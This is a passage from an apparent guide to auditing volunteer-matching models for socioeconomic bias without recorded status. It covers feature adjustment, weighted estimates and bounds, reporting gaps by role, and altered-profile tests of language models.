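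A volunteer platform could keep similar lists, but it would need a separate set for each type of role. For example, a second language belongs on the green list for translating letters but on the red list for packing boxes. Regulators haven't given lenders a firm limit on how revealing a feature can be, so a volunteer platform can't adopt one from them. Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of features that people have already reviewed and accepted, and using those as reference points.

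*Removing* a feature is the simplest response and the easiest to explain. Lenders commonly use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove each feature in turn, retrain the model and check whether the gap between groups narrows. Several people Black and colleagues interviewed considered this outdated for complex models. Removing one feature does little when others contain the same information. For example, removing a volunteer's availability does little if the model still uses a record of 30 weekday trips. Some lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

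*Adjusting* a feature keeps part of its information. Sharma gives the example of trimming a long credit history so it no longer reveals a borrower's age. A volunteer platform could count at most, say, 50 hours of past volunteering. The model could still distinguish a beginner from an experienced volunteer, but someone with 400 hours would gain nothing from the other 350.

Sharma's feature adjuster automates this. It uses each person's other features to calculate a correction, so that the corrected feature reveals less about the protected attribute. The adjuster is trained on data that includes that attribute, but doesn't require it afterward. The table shows the results for education in the Folktables data, where the model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Accuracy in the table measures how well the model ranked high earners above low earners, and was 0.887 without education.

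| Version of the education feature | Bayes factor | Accuracy gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.16 | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 2.40 | 0.0091 |
| Stronger adjustment | 1.45 | 0.0079 |
| Strongest adjustment | 1.23 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 1.83 | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 0.97 | 0 |

The stronger adjustment removed most of the excess evidence about race and kept over three-quarters of the benefit. Adding noise eliminated the benefit and left more of the evidence. But the whole benefit was only about 0.01, so a small charity might reasonably delete the feature rather than do the work of adjusting it.

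Unlike a cap, the adjuster can give two volunteers with the same qualification different values for it, because the correction depends on their other features. That would be difficult to explain to either of them. Sharma measured what the feature revealed and how accurate the model was, but not whether the model's decisions became more equal, and other features could still produce the same gap.

Keeping a feature is reasonable if the role needs it and someone records why. Lenders prepare a business justification memo for a model that produces unequal results. In it, they list the model's features, performance and test results, and state whether they found a fairer alternative and, if so, why they rejected it. A platform could write a one-page version for each flagged feature.

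Written reasons can become a formality. Black and colleagues found that some lenders produced memos mainly to satisfy regulators, and that some rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One person they interviewed said that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A volunteer platform could avoid this inconsistency by setting its tolerance in advance. If it doesn't retrain until the completion rate has dropped by two points, it would have little reason to reject a two-point loss that makes the model fairer.

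The interviews also suggest that many firms would not do this work without pressure from regulators. Volunteer platforms face no comparable supervision over socioeconomic status, so a funder or board member may have to insist on the work.

### When the survey doesn't resemble the volunteers

The people who join a platform may differ from the people in a national survey, which can reverse a result. In the earlier invented example of a platform where many volunteers were not in work, low-income volunteers were more likely than others to be free on weekdays overall, but less likely among those with jobs. An auditor who used the overall figures to test a corporate volunteering scheme would get the direction of the difference wrong.

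The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing respondents who resemble the platform's users. For a corporate scheme, these would be employed people, ideally ones who volunteer. The auditor can then weight the respondents to match the ages and locations of the platform's users. If the share of people free on weekdays is still twice as high in the weighted survey as on the platform, the survey is a poor guide to availability. Matching figures are reassuring, but the platform's low-income volunteers could still be an unusual group.

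A difference in base rates is easier to handle. If 30% of the survey's respondents are of low status but the auditor believes that only 10% of the platform's volunteers are, the threshold for a *B* of 3 falls from 56% to 25%. The Bayes factor stays the same as long as the feature is as common within each status group on the platform as it is in the survey. The auditor can't check that without knowing volunteers' status, so it makes sense to repeat the test on several age groups and regions. A feature that ranks near the top in all of them is probably a strong indicator of status on the platform too.

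Datta and colleagues point out that a reviewer can dismiss a proxy that exists only in the dataset, but nobody reviews one that the dataset doesn't show. For trustee posts and other roles where a place matters most, someone who knows the volunteers should therefore review the features that passed as well as those that failed.

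## Estimating gaps in match rates when status is unknown

Testing a feature shows what a model could learn about socioeconomic status, but not whether low-status volunteers get fewer places. An auditor needs match rates by status for that. A platform that never recorded status can't calculate these rates directly, but it may be able to estimate them, because a match rate describes a group and estimating it doesn't require knowing each person's status. If half of a district's volunteers have low status and the platform placed 200 people from that district, a first guess is that about 100 of the placements went to low-status volunteers. That guess could be badly wrong, and much of the research on these methods examines how large the error can be.

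### From postcodes to probabilities

The easiest method uses postcodes, which many platforms already hold. The auditor looks up each postcode in an area deprivation index, sorts volunteers into bands from the most to the least deprived areas, and compares the bands' match rates. If people in the most deprived band are matched at half the rate of people in the least deprived one, the platform has reason to investigate. This is a sound way to compare areas, but not to compare richer and poorer volunteers, because a person's income can differ from what is typical of their area. Kerry, the low-paid museum receptionist in the earlier example, would count as well off because of her postcode.

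To estimate the gap in match rates between low-status volunteers and others, the auditor needs to know what share of each area's volunteers have low status. An area's rank on a deprivation index doesn't give this share, because an area can be among the most deprived tenth even if most of its residents aren't poor. Census tables or a large survey may give the proportion of residents in low-income households. If that proportion is 50%, the auditor can start by assigning every volunteer from the area a 50% probability of low status.

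American regulators have done something similar for race, because companies offering credit cards or car loans generally can't ask applicants about it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. Regulators relied on it in a case that cost a major car lender $98 million.

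A volunteer platform could use a listed skill in place of the surname. In the earlier invented shortlist, 20% of low-status volunteers and 60% of the others had a certain professional skill, so having that skill multiplies a volunteer's odds of low status by 1/3. If half the people in the volunteer's area have low status, the odds fall from 1 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. If 10% do, the probability falls from 10% to about 4%.

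This multiplication assumes that, among people of the same status, the skill is equally common in every area. If skilled people cluster in particular neighbourhoods whatever their status, the auditor counts some of the same information twice. The probabilities also have to be right on average, so that about a quarter of the people given a 25% chance of having low status do have it. The platform can check this only by asking some of its volunteers about their status.

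### The weighted estimate

Once every volunteer has a probability, Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in one group and partly in the other. Someone with a 25% probability of low status counts as a quarter of a low-status volunteer and three-quarters of a better-off one. The weighted estimate is

low-status match rate = Σ *pᵢyᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is volunteer *i*'s probability of low status and *yᵢ* is 1 if the platform matched that person and 0 if it didn't. For the other group, 1 − *pᵢ* replaces *pᵢ*.

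In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 volunteers in each of two areas. The last two rows of the table assume that, within an area, matching is unrelated to status.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-status volunteers | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) |
| All matched volunteers | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Estimated low-status volunteers matched | 100 | 40 |
| Estimated other volunteers matched | 100 | 360 |

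The estimated match rate is 23.3% (140 of 600) for low-status volunteers and 32.9% (460 of 1,400) for the rest. The whole gap of 9.5 percentage points comes from where people live.

The method therefore can't detect differences in match rates by status within an area. Suppose the platform matched 60 of Area A's 500 low-status volunteers and 20 of Area B's 100, with each area's totals unchanged. The true rates would be 13.3% for low-status volunteers and 37.1% for the rest, a gap of 23.8 points, but the weighted estimate would still be 9.5.

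Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only source of error in the weighted estimate, provided that the probabilities are right and the sample is large. For the low-status match rate, the error is

average of *s*(1 − *s*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁) ÷ base rate,

where *s* is the low-status share in a volunteer's area, *r*₁ is the match rate of low-status volunteers there, and *r*₀ is the match rate of their better-off neighbours. In the example this is 0.03 ÷ 0.3, or 10 points, which is the difference between the estimated 23.3% and the true 13.3%.

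The formula also shows that the weighted estimate understates the gap if low-status volunteers do worse than their neighbours and overstates it if they do better. Someone who knows the platform may be able to say which is more likely. A charity filling trustee posts probably doesn't favour poorer applicants over their neighbours, so an estimate of 9.5 points would be a reasonable minimum. It's harder to say for weekday food deliveries, because retired people on small pensions may be freer than the office workers next door.

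### Why yes-or-no labels distort the gap

Auditors often turn each person's probability of being low status into a label. They label people low status if that probability is above a cut-off, label them better off if their probability of being better off is above the same cut-off, and leave out everyone in between. These labels simplify the rest of the audit, but Chen and colleagues show that they can greatly distort the estimated gap in match rates.

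The example uses two imaginary lenders. Each serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people, one with 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, the other with the numbers reversed. An auditor who labels people by neighbourhood puts everyone in the first neighbourhood in the advantaged group. The weighted figures in the table follow from the same numbers.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with yes-or-no labels | Weighted gap |
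|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Prefers the first neighbourhood, but favours disadvantaged people within each | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

With the first lender, the labels miss the 30 disadvantaged people who got loans and the 30 advantaged people who didn't. These people make the true gap smaller than the gap between neighbourhoods. The weighted estimate is right because this lender decides only by neighbourhood. The second lender treats people in the same neighbourhood differently, so the weighted estimate is also wrong, but by much less than the estimate from the labels.

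In the two-area volunteer example, labelling everyone in Area A as low status and everyone in Area B as better off gives match rates of 20% and 40%. The 20-point gap is just the difference between the areas, and it is more than twice the weighted estimate. If the auditor assigns a label only when its probability is above 50%, no one in Area A gets a label and the audit has no low-status group.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded race. They predicted race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone and compared the estimated gaps in approval rates with the true ones. The labelling method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cut-off generally increased the overstatement. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of unlabelled applicants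 from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted method understated the gaps, because most people lived in neighbourhoods where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

A low cut-off did better in this data only because two errors partly cancelled out, so Chen and colleagues warn against treating it as the safer choice. The pattern was different for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were more likely to live in mixed neighbourhoods. For them, labels could produce errors in either direction, and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

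The direction could differ again for volunteers. Mortgage approval rates tend to be higher in richer neighbourhoods, but a food rescue platform might send most of its notifications to a poor district near the city centre. Labelling volunteers' status by area could then make low-status volunteers look favoured even if their better-off neighbours got most of the trips.

Labels can also make a gap look smaller when their errors have nothing to do with matching. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of low-status volunteers and 10% of the others as low status, whether or not they were matched. It labels 31% of a platform's 300 matched volunteers and 45% of its 700 unmatched ones. Taken at face value, the labels give match rates of 23% for low-status volunteers and 35% for the others. But an auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the totals:

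true share = (share labelled − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

This gives a low-status share of 30% among matched volunteers and 50% among unmatched ones. The corrected match rates are about 20% for low-status volunteers and 38% for the others, so the gap is 17 points rather than 12.

Quantification means estimating the size of a group without trying to label each member correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies it to gaps between groups. The correction above works only if the error rates are the same for matched and unmatched people. An auditor who labels by postcode can't assume they are, because postcode may also affect who gets matched.

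### What two datasets can't settle

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, take a more cautious approach. They assume the auditor has two datasets. The platform's records contain matches, a census or survey contains status, and both contain some shared variables, such as postcode. The auditor can't link individuals across the two datasets.

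Kallus and colleagues prove that the two datasets are generally compatible with many different gaps, unless the shared variables perfectly predict either status or the outcome. More records of the same kind don't help, so a platform with a million volunteers would face the same uncertainty as one with 2,000. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate every gap that the data allow.

For an area with *n* volunteers, of whom *L* have low status and *m* were matched, the number who are both must lie between

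max(0, *L* + *m* − *n*) and min(*L*, *m*).

In Area A, 500 volunteers have low status and 200 volunteers were matched, so between 0 and 200 low-status volunteers could have been matched. In Area B, the number could be between 0 and 100. In total, the platform may have matched between 0 and 300 of its 600 low-status volunteers, a match rate of 0% to 50%.

If no low-status volunteers were matched, all 600 matches went to the other 1,400 volunteers, whose match rate is 42.9%. If half of the low-status volunteers were matched, the others' rate is 21.4%. Low-status volunteers could therefore be 43 points behind or 29 points ahead.

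Both extremes are far-fetched, but the records don't exclude even a rate of 50%, which would mean that every match in Area A went to a low-status volunteer. The weighted estimate of 9.5 points depends on the assumption that neighbours have equal chances of being matched. An auditor should report the estimate with the range and explain why that assumption is reasonable for the roles in question.

An assumption about direction can narrow the range considerably. If the auditor assumes that low-status volunteers are never matched at a higher rate than their neighbours, the low-status match rate can't exceed 23.3%, and the gap must be between 9.5 and 43 points. Because the assumption is explicit, people can dispute it.

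### How extra shared variables narrow the range

If the platform and the survey both record whether people have office jobs, the auditor can apply the same limits to four smaller groups.

| Area and job | Volunteers | Low status | Matched | Low-status volunteers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, office job | 500 | 50 | 120 | 0 to 50 |
| Area A, no office job | 500 | 450 | 80 | 30 to 80 |
| Area B, office job | 900 | 20 | 375 | 0 to 20 |
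| Area B, no office job | 100 | 80 | 25 | 5 to 25 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 35 to 175 |

The totals for each area are unchanged, but the low-status match rate must now be between 5.8% and 29.2%, and the others' rate between 30.4% and 40.4%. The gap is between 1 and 35 points, so low-status volunteers have a lower match rate however the matches are distributed within the four groups.

The range shrinks because job type is strongly related to status. In Area A, 90% of volunteers without office jobs have low status and only 50 do not, so at least 30 of the 80 matches in that group must have gone to low-status volunteers. A variable unrelated to both status and matching, such as month of birth, would not change the range.

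Variables that predict the match help too. The invented shortlist described earlier admitted everyone who had a certain skill and was free on weekdays. If a survey of people who resemble the platform's volunteers recorded that skill, weekday availability and status, the auditor could apply the rule to the respondents and calculate the shortlist rates directly, with no assumption about neighbours. Chen and colleagues similarly note that the weighted estimate has no error from such an assumption if the auditor predicts status from all of the model's inputs. Notifications are therefore easier to audit than placements, because a coordinator who chooses between candidates may react to things that no dataset records.

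In practice, the range of possible gaps can stay wide, as it did when Kallus and colleagues used location and income to study racial gaps in mortgage lending. Assuming that race and outcomes were related in similar ways at similar incomes narrowed the range only slightly. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the range was small because genetic data predicted race so well. The data that volunteer platforms ordinarily hold are unlikely to predict status that precisely.

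In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested how wide such ranges tend to be. Their example was a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations and has census data on occupation and ethnicity. They searched for every combination of the three variables that fits both sources, calculated the gap for each one, and reported the smallest, largest and average gaps. They ran 25,000 simulations, with 25 pairs of datasets for each of 1,000 invented populations.

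The true gap fell inside the range every time, but the ranges were 57 percentage points wide on average, which would often be too wide to show which group was ahead. Ramineni and colleagues also found that the average of the possible gaps was close to the truth, with a mean error of −0.2 points. That mean understates the typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The standard deviation was 15 points, so an auditor who relied on the average in a single case could easily be wrong by more than the 9.5-point gap in the two-area example.

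Results on real data were more encouraging. In the Adult census data, every possible ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, so an auditor could have reported a large disparity without knowing anyone's sex. Ramineni and colleagues also tried assuming, as the weighted estimate does, that people with the same value of the shared variable have the same chances whatever their group. The resulting ratio was off by 0.047 in the Adult data and by less than 0.001 in a dataset on reoffending. The assumption can evidently work well, but an auditor without status data can't tell how well it will work on their dataset.

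The range calculation covered only three yes-or-no variables. Adding more makes the search much slower, although Kallus and colleagues give formulas that avoid it when there are only two groups to compare.

### Residents and registered volunteers

Census figures cover everyone in an area, while a match rate covers only those who registered. In the English survey described earlier, people in routine and manual jobs formally volunteered at about half the rate of people in higher managerial and professional jobs. If low-status residents also register with the platform at half the rate of other residents, they will make up only a third of the volunteers in an area where they are half the population.

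In the two-area example, this would reduce the number of low-status volunteers from 600 to about 386. The weighted estimate hardly changes, with match rates of 22.7% and 31.7%, a gap of 9 points. But the range of possible low-status match rates widens from 0–50% to 0–65%, because Area A's 200 matches could be a larger share of the smaller group.

Uneven recruitment has a bigger effect. Suppose a charity in Area A recruits volunteers through a jobcentre, so 80% of them have low status, compared with 50% of residents, while Area B's volunteers resemble its residents. The weighted gap would then be 14 points, but an auditor using the residents' figures would still report 9.5.

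Kallus and colleagues point out that the reference dataset can have a different mix of areas from the platform, as long as people with the same values of the shared variables are equally likely to belong to the group in both. A survey with too many Londoners is therefore usable if Londoners in the survey are as likely to belong to the group as Londoners on the platform. Ramineni and colleagues found that their ranges stayed about equally wide when the two sources didn't match, but they measured the mismatch by how common each value of the shared variable was, so we can infer little from this about volunteers who are unlike their own neighbours.

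As with tests of individual features, it helps to use only survey respondents who volunteer. If there are too few, the auditor can repeat the calculation with several registration rates and report how much the gap changes. The results should also include a line for missing postcodes, because people in temporary housing may be the most likely to leave the field blank.

### What an audit with incomplete data should report

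The result of an incomplete audit can mislead even if the arithmetic is right. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare five ways of training a model and recommend one. The audits used American census data and four prediction tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods and checked whether the audit's recommendation changed.

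When labels were hidden, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reruns also drew different samples of people and so varied more than the audits with hidden labels did. Still, a reader who saw only the 37.3% would probably blame the missing labels for ordinary instability.

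With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. This figure was inflated because three of the five methods produced identical models without labels, and the audit chose between them alphabetically. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar hid labels from the training methods but always used the true ones to measure the gaps, so these results don't show that platforms can do without data on status. A volunteer platform usually has to measure the gaps without labels, which is the harder problem.

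Tomar proposes that every audit report should include nine items, which answer three broader questions.

| Question | What the audit report should include |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every option considered; the rule for choosing between them; any options that make identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often the result changes when someone reruns the audit; how many people's labels are missing; whether some groups are likelier to have missing labels |
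| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combined groups, such as women of one race; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group is worst off and how often that changes |

The third question matters because a gap can close without anyone benefiting. One of the five methods, which sets different cut-offs for different groups to equalise their error rates, reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off group. A volunteer platform could similarly cut two groups' match rates from 20% and 40% to 15% each and report that it had eliminated the gap. Publishing each group's match rate as well as the gap would expose this.

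New York City already requires some of the nine items by law. According to Tomar, its rules on automated hiring tools require published audits to state how many people's demographic category is unknown. A platform that estimates status would do the equivalent by publishing the reference dataset and its date, the measure of status, the weighted estimate, the full range, and the number of volunteers it couldn't link to an area. Readers could then see that a gap of 9.5 points depends on an assumption about neighbours.

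### Why gaps should be reported by role

Even with good data on individuals, an auditor can miss a gap by pooling data from different roles. The clearest evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each position, a model labeled applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider anyone it didn't recommend.

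Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the pooled figures passed. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), the new study disputes the question pymetrics asked but doesn't dispute its maths.

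When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.32% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to positions that failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling positions hides these failures. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average.

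The gaps appeared even though the games contained no overt demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The study is about race and paid work, so its percentages don't apply to socioeconomic status and volunteering, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for any two groups. In this invented example, 200 volunteers of low socioeconomic status and 200 others apply for two kinds of role.

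| Role | Low-status applicants placed | Other applicants placed |
|---|---|---|
| Packing boxes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Trustee | 5 of 50 (10%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Both roles | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |

The overall placement rates are identical, but better-off applicants are six times as likely to become trustees. An auditor who published only the bottom row would report no gap.

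Reporting by role can leave very small samples, because a charity may need one treasurer and get eight applications. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They also corrected for chance, since a few of several hundred positions will show large gaps by luck. The correction reduced the share of positions that failed the test for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

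Grouping similar roles gives larger samples but can again hide gaps in individual roles. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the Black selection rate was 81% of the highest group's, just enough to pass, but one in six of those positions failed when tested individually. Volunteer platforms should therefore group roles by what they offer and require, and keep trustee posts apart from other committee work if volunteers are selected for them differently. They should report groups too small to analyse as untested.

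Gaps in small groups are even harder to measure when status is estimated. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race, which was missing for about 60% of applicants, and didn't try to guess the rest. They expect this led them to undercount the affected positions. A platform that relies on postcodes has no confirmed labels, and with 30 applicants for a role, a handful of unusual people could completely change the weighted estimate. The platform will probably have to combine roles into a few broad groups and ask about status directly only for the ones that matter most.

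A breakdown by role also misses people whom the software rejects for every role they apply for. Among people who applied for four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Many charities on a volunteer platform may use the same matching model, so a person with an unusual profile could score poorly with all of them. The platform can count these people without knowing their status, then use the weighted estimate to check whether they come disproportionately from the low-status group.

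## Altered-profile experiments and measures that need no group labels

An auditor can learn a lot about a matching model without knowing or estimating any real volunteer's socioeconomic status. The auditor can invent volunteers, change one detail at a time and see how their rankings change. The auditor can also measure how unevenly a platform distributes its invitations, regardless of who receives them.

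### How to run an altered-profile experiment

In an altered-profile experiment, the auditor submits matched synthetic profiles that differ in one feature, such as weekday availability or a professional title, and compares the results. If adding "chartered accountant" moves a profile from 40th to 12th place for a box-packing shift, the title must have caused the move, because nothing else changed. Economists have long tested employers similarly by answering job advertisements with fictitious CVs.

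The experiment closest to volunteer matching comes from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, whose staff tested a language model the platform uses. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) combined realistic skills, working hours, ratings and other attributes into 10,800 freelancer profiles and paired each one with 16 project briefs. The model scored every pair three times for the probability of hiring, on a scale of 0 to 10. Because the attributes varied independently, the effect of a feature is the difference between average scores. The table compares each value with that of a well-matched candidate.

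| Freelancer's profile | Average effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief asks for | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those in the brief | −0.7 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires attendance | −0.5 |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

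The model penalises freelancers 20 times as much for having no history on the platform as for having a lower degree. If a volunteer-matching model behaved similarly, an auditor who looked only at qualifications would miss the larger penalty, which would fall on people who have mostly helped their neighbours and so have no record on the platform. The small effect of part-time hours probably wouldn't carry over, because the model's explanations described a freelancer's schedule as negotiable, whereas a food bank's Tuesday shift is fixed.

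Combining every value with every other also produces profiles of people who are unlikely to exist, such as a surgeon with no qualifications. An auditor can learn little about how the model treats real volunteers from its response to these profiles, and can avoid them by starting from typical profiles and leaving out implausible combinations. Changing one feature alone can miss its indirect effects, so the auditor should also change some features together, such as a job title and the board memberships that usually come with it.

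Auditors should choose the comparison profile as carefully as the altered one. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine language models on 620 CVs that differed only in a paragraph about interests and community activities. When the models had to choose between a CV with a neutral paragraph and the same CV without one, they picked the one with the paragraph about 65% of the time. For paragraphs with ethnic or cultural cues, the figure was 59% to 63%, so most of the preference was for having a paragraph at all. To test whether a model favours golfers, an auditor should therefore compare golf with another hobby rather than with no hobby at all.

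Presentation order can also create a false result. The models in Chen and Xiao's study overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. When the models had to choose between a candidate with Anglo cues and another candidate, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once they could declare a tie. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) dealt with order by running each comparison twice with the positions swapped. An auditor testing longer lists can shuffle them.

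Allowing ties isn't always appropriate, because a ranked list has to put somebody first. The test should use the same kind of decision as the platform, since a model that looks fair when it scores people one at a time may be less fair when it compares them. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank three freelancers instead of scoring them separately, it gave more weight to education and to the gender and ethnicity suggested by names, and less to experience and reputation.

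The base profiles should be good enough to have a chance but not so good that they always succeed. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so no difference could appear. Tan and colleagues gave each base CV a small weakness so that the added details could raise its score as well as lower it. They also wrote five versions of each set of details, which keeps a result from depending on a single unusual hobby. Repeated runs are an easy way to guard against random variation. At Malt, only 2.5% of pairs got different scores across the three runs, but the researchers had set the model to be as consistent as possible.

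These experiments don't require a charity to read a fake application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an experiment built on 6,007 real job postings in which language models, not employers, evaluated fictitious candidates. A volunteer platform can likewise test fictitious profiles on a copy of its model with messages switched off. Fake sign-ups on the live site would waste coordinators' time and could affect other volunteers. On VolunteerMatch, each one would push a real role down the list, and on a platform that retrains its model on claims, the fake claims would enter the training data.

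### Experiments with signals of class

Researchers have tested for years how employers react to signs of class, usually hobbies. Contexts, a sociology magazine, describes an audit in which Rivera and Tilcsik sent 316 American law offices CVs signalling a higher or lower class background. The offices called back 16% of the higher-class men, 1% of the lower-class men, 4% of the higher-class women and 6% of the lower-class women. The advantage for higher-class men is large, but it rests on few callbacks, about 13 against one for lower-class men if the CVs were divided evenly among the four groups.

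Other experiments found narrower effects. *The Labor Market Value of Taste* (2021) reports an audit in four American cities where highbrow interests helped women applying for customer-facing jobs but made no consistent difference to anyone else. University of Copenhagen's *Online social class cues and employability* (2025) describes a German experiment in which job applicants' social media profiles showed highbrow or lowbrow activities. People showed no overall preference but favoured the higher-class candidates when the activities were unrelated to the job. That is a reason for a volunteer platform to withhold hobbies from both the model and the coordinator unless the role involves them.

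Stating someone's class outright in a profile can strongly affect a language model's answers. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, collected 243,000 answers from six models acting as school counsellors. The descriptions of students were identical except for labels such as "low-income" or "affluent". With no other information about the student, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 4. Across all the questions analysed, the average effect of a class label was 0.31 points when the description contained nothing else and 0.08 when it included average grades and attendance.

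A volunteer's first profile is often nearly empty, and a model may be most likely to rely on stereotypes at that point. An auditor should therefore test sparse profiles as well as full ones. Asking newcomers a few concrete questions about what they can do may also help.

Other models have favoured poorer people. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four older open models decide on college applications from 30,000 synthetic students. One model rejected nearly everyone. In the other three, after adjusting for academic performance, eligibility for a fee waiver, which goes to students from poorer families, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.6 to 5.9, depending on the model and the prompt. Living in a postcode one income quintile higher had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, multiplying the odds by 1.03 to 1.08.

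Volunteer profiles contain postcodes but rarely mention a fee waiver or use the words "low-income", so the effects on a volunteer platform would probably be smaller than the large ones in these experiments. The direction of the effects in these experiments also doesn't predict their direction on a volunteer platform. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) is closer to volunteer matching because it tested which universities language models recommend to people of different economic classes. For "low-class" users, the average reputation score of one model's recommendations was 41% lower. An auditor of a volunteer platform should therefore record which roles each profile gets as well as how many.

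Scores can differ even when final decisions barely do. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated hiring committees in which a language model played several roles, and varied signals such as hobbies and the prestige of a candidate's university. Hiring rates for graduates of top-tier and third-tier universities differed by only one or two percentage points, but all three models tested gave the top-tier graduates higher scores. The committees were lenient, hiring about 93% of candidates in the baseline runs of a follow-up test, so a lower score rarely led to rejection. A lower score would matter more at UNV, where recruiters see hundreds of applicants listed by score.

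Zhao and colleagues also told the models to keep such signals separate from evidence of ability. This instruction and two others together cut their overall measure of unfairness by 72%, but reliance on university, city and hobbies fell least. A platform that doesn't want its model to consider hobbies should remove them from the input instead of telling the model to ignore them.

Even then, other text may reveal a person's background, though a model that can infer it doesn't necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao's models identified the intended ethnic or cultural group about 76% of the time from a paragraph of interests and activities. When the models scored the same CVs for a job, the average effect of minority cues compared with Anglo ones was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

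### From feature effects to a gap in match rates

An altered-profile experiment shows how much a feature matters to the model. A survey shows how much more common the feature is among better-off people. If the model is additive, meaning that each feature adds a fixed amount whatever the rest of the profile contains, the auditor can multiply the two figures for each feature and sum the results:

gap in match rates = Σ (effect of feature × difference in prevalence).

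Suppose a professional skill adds 40 percentage points to a volunteer's chance of making the shortlist, and weekday hours add 30. In the invented example used earlier, the skill was 40 points more common among better-off volunteers and free weekdays 25 points more common. The expected gap is

0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 25 = 23.5 points.

The skill accounts for 16 of those points, so a charity that wants to narrow the gap could start by checking whether the role needs it. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the same people have both the skill and free weekdays, because in an additive model that overlap doesn't affect the gap, so the two prevalence figures can come from different surveys.

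The calculation assumes that the survey's figures hold for the platform's volunteers and that the effects are the same for both status groups. It also leaves out every feature the auditor didn't test. If the model also gives credit for past volunteering, and better-off people have done more of it, the real gap is larger than 23.5 points. Chances can't exceed 100%, so these effects are possible only if someone with neither feature has at most a 30% chance.

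The additive assumption often fails when a cut-off turns scores into a shortlist, even if the scores themselves are close to additive. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a simple weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in their model's scores. Suppose a model gives 4 points for the skill and 3 for free weekdays, and the auditor tests all four combinations equally often. The last column shows the gap the auditor would calculate by adding the average effects.

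| Score needed | Who makes the shortlist | Low-status volunteers | Other volunteers | True gap | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | People with both | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 32.5 points |
| 4 | People with the skill | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 40 points |
| 3 | People with either | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 32.5 points |

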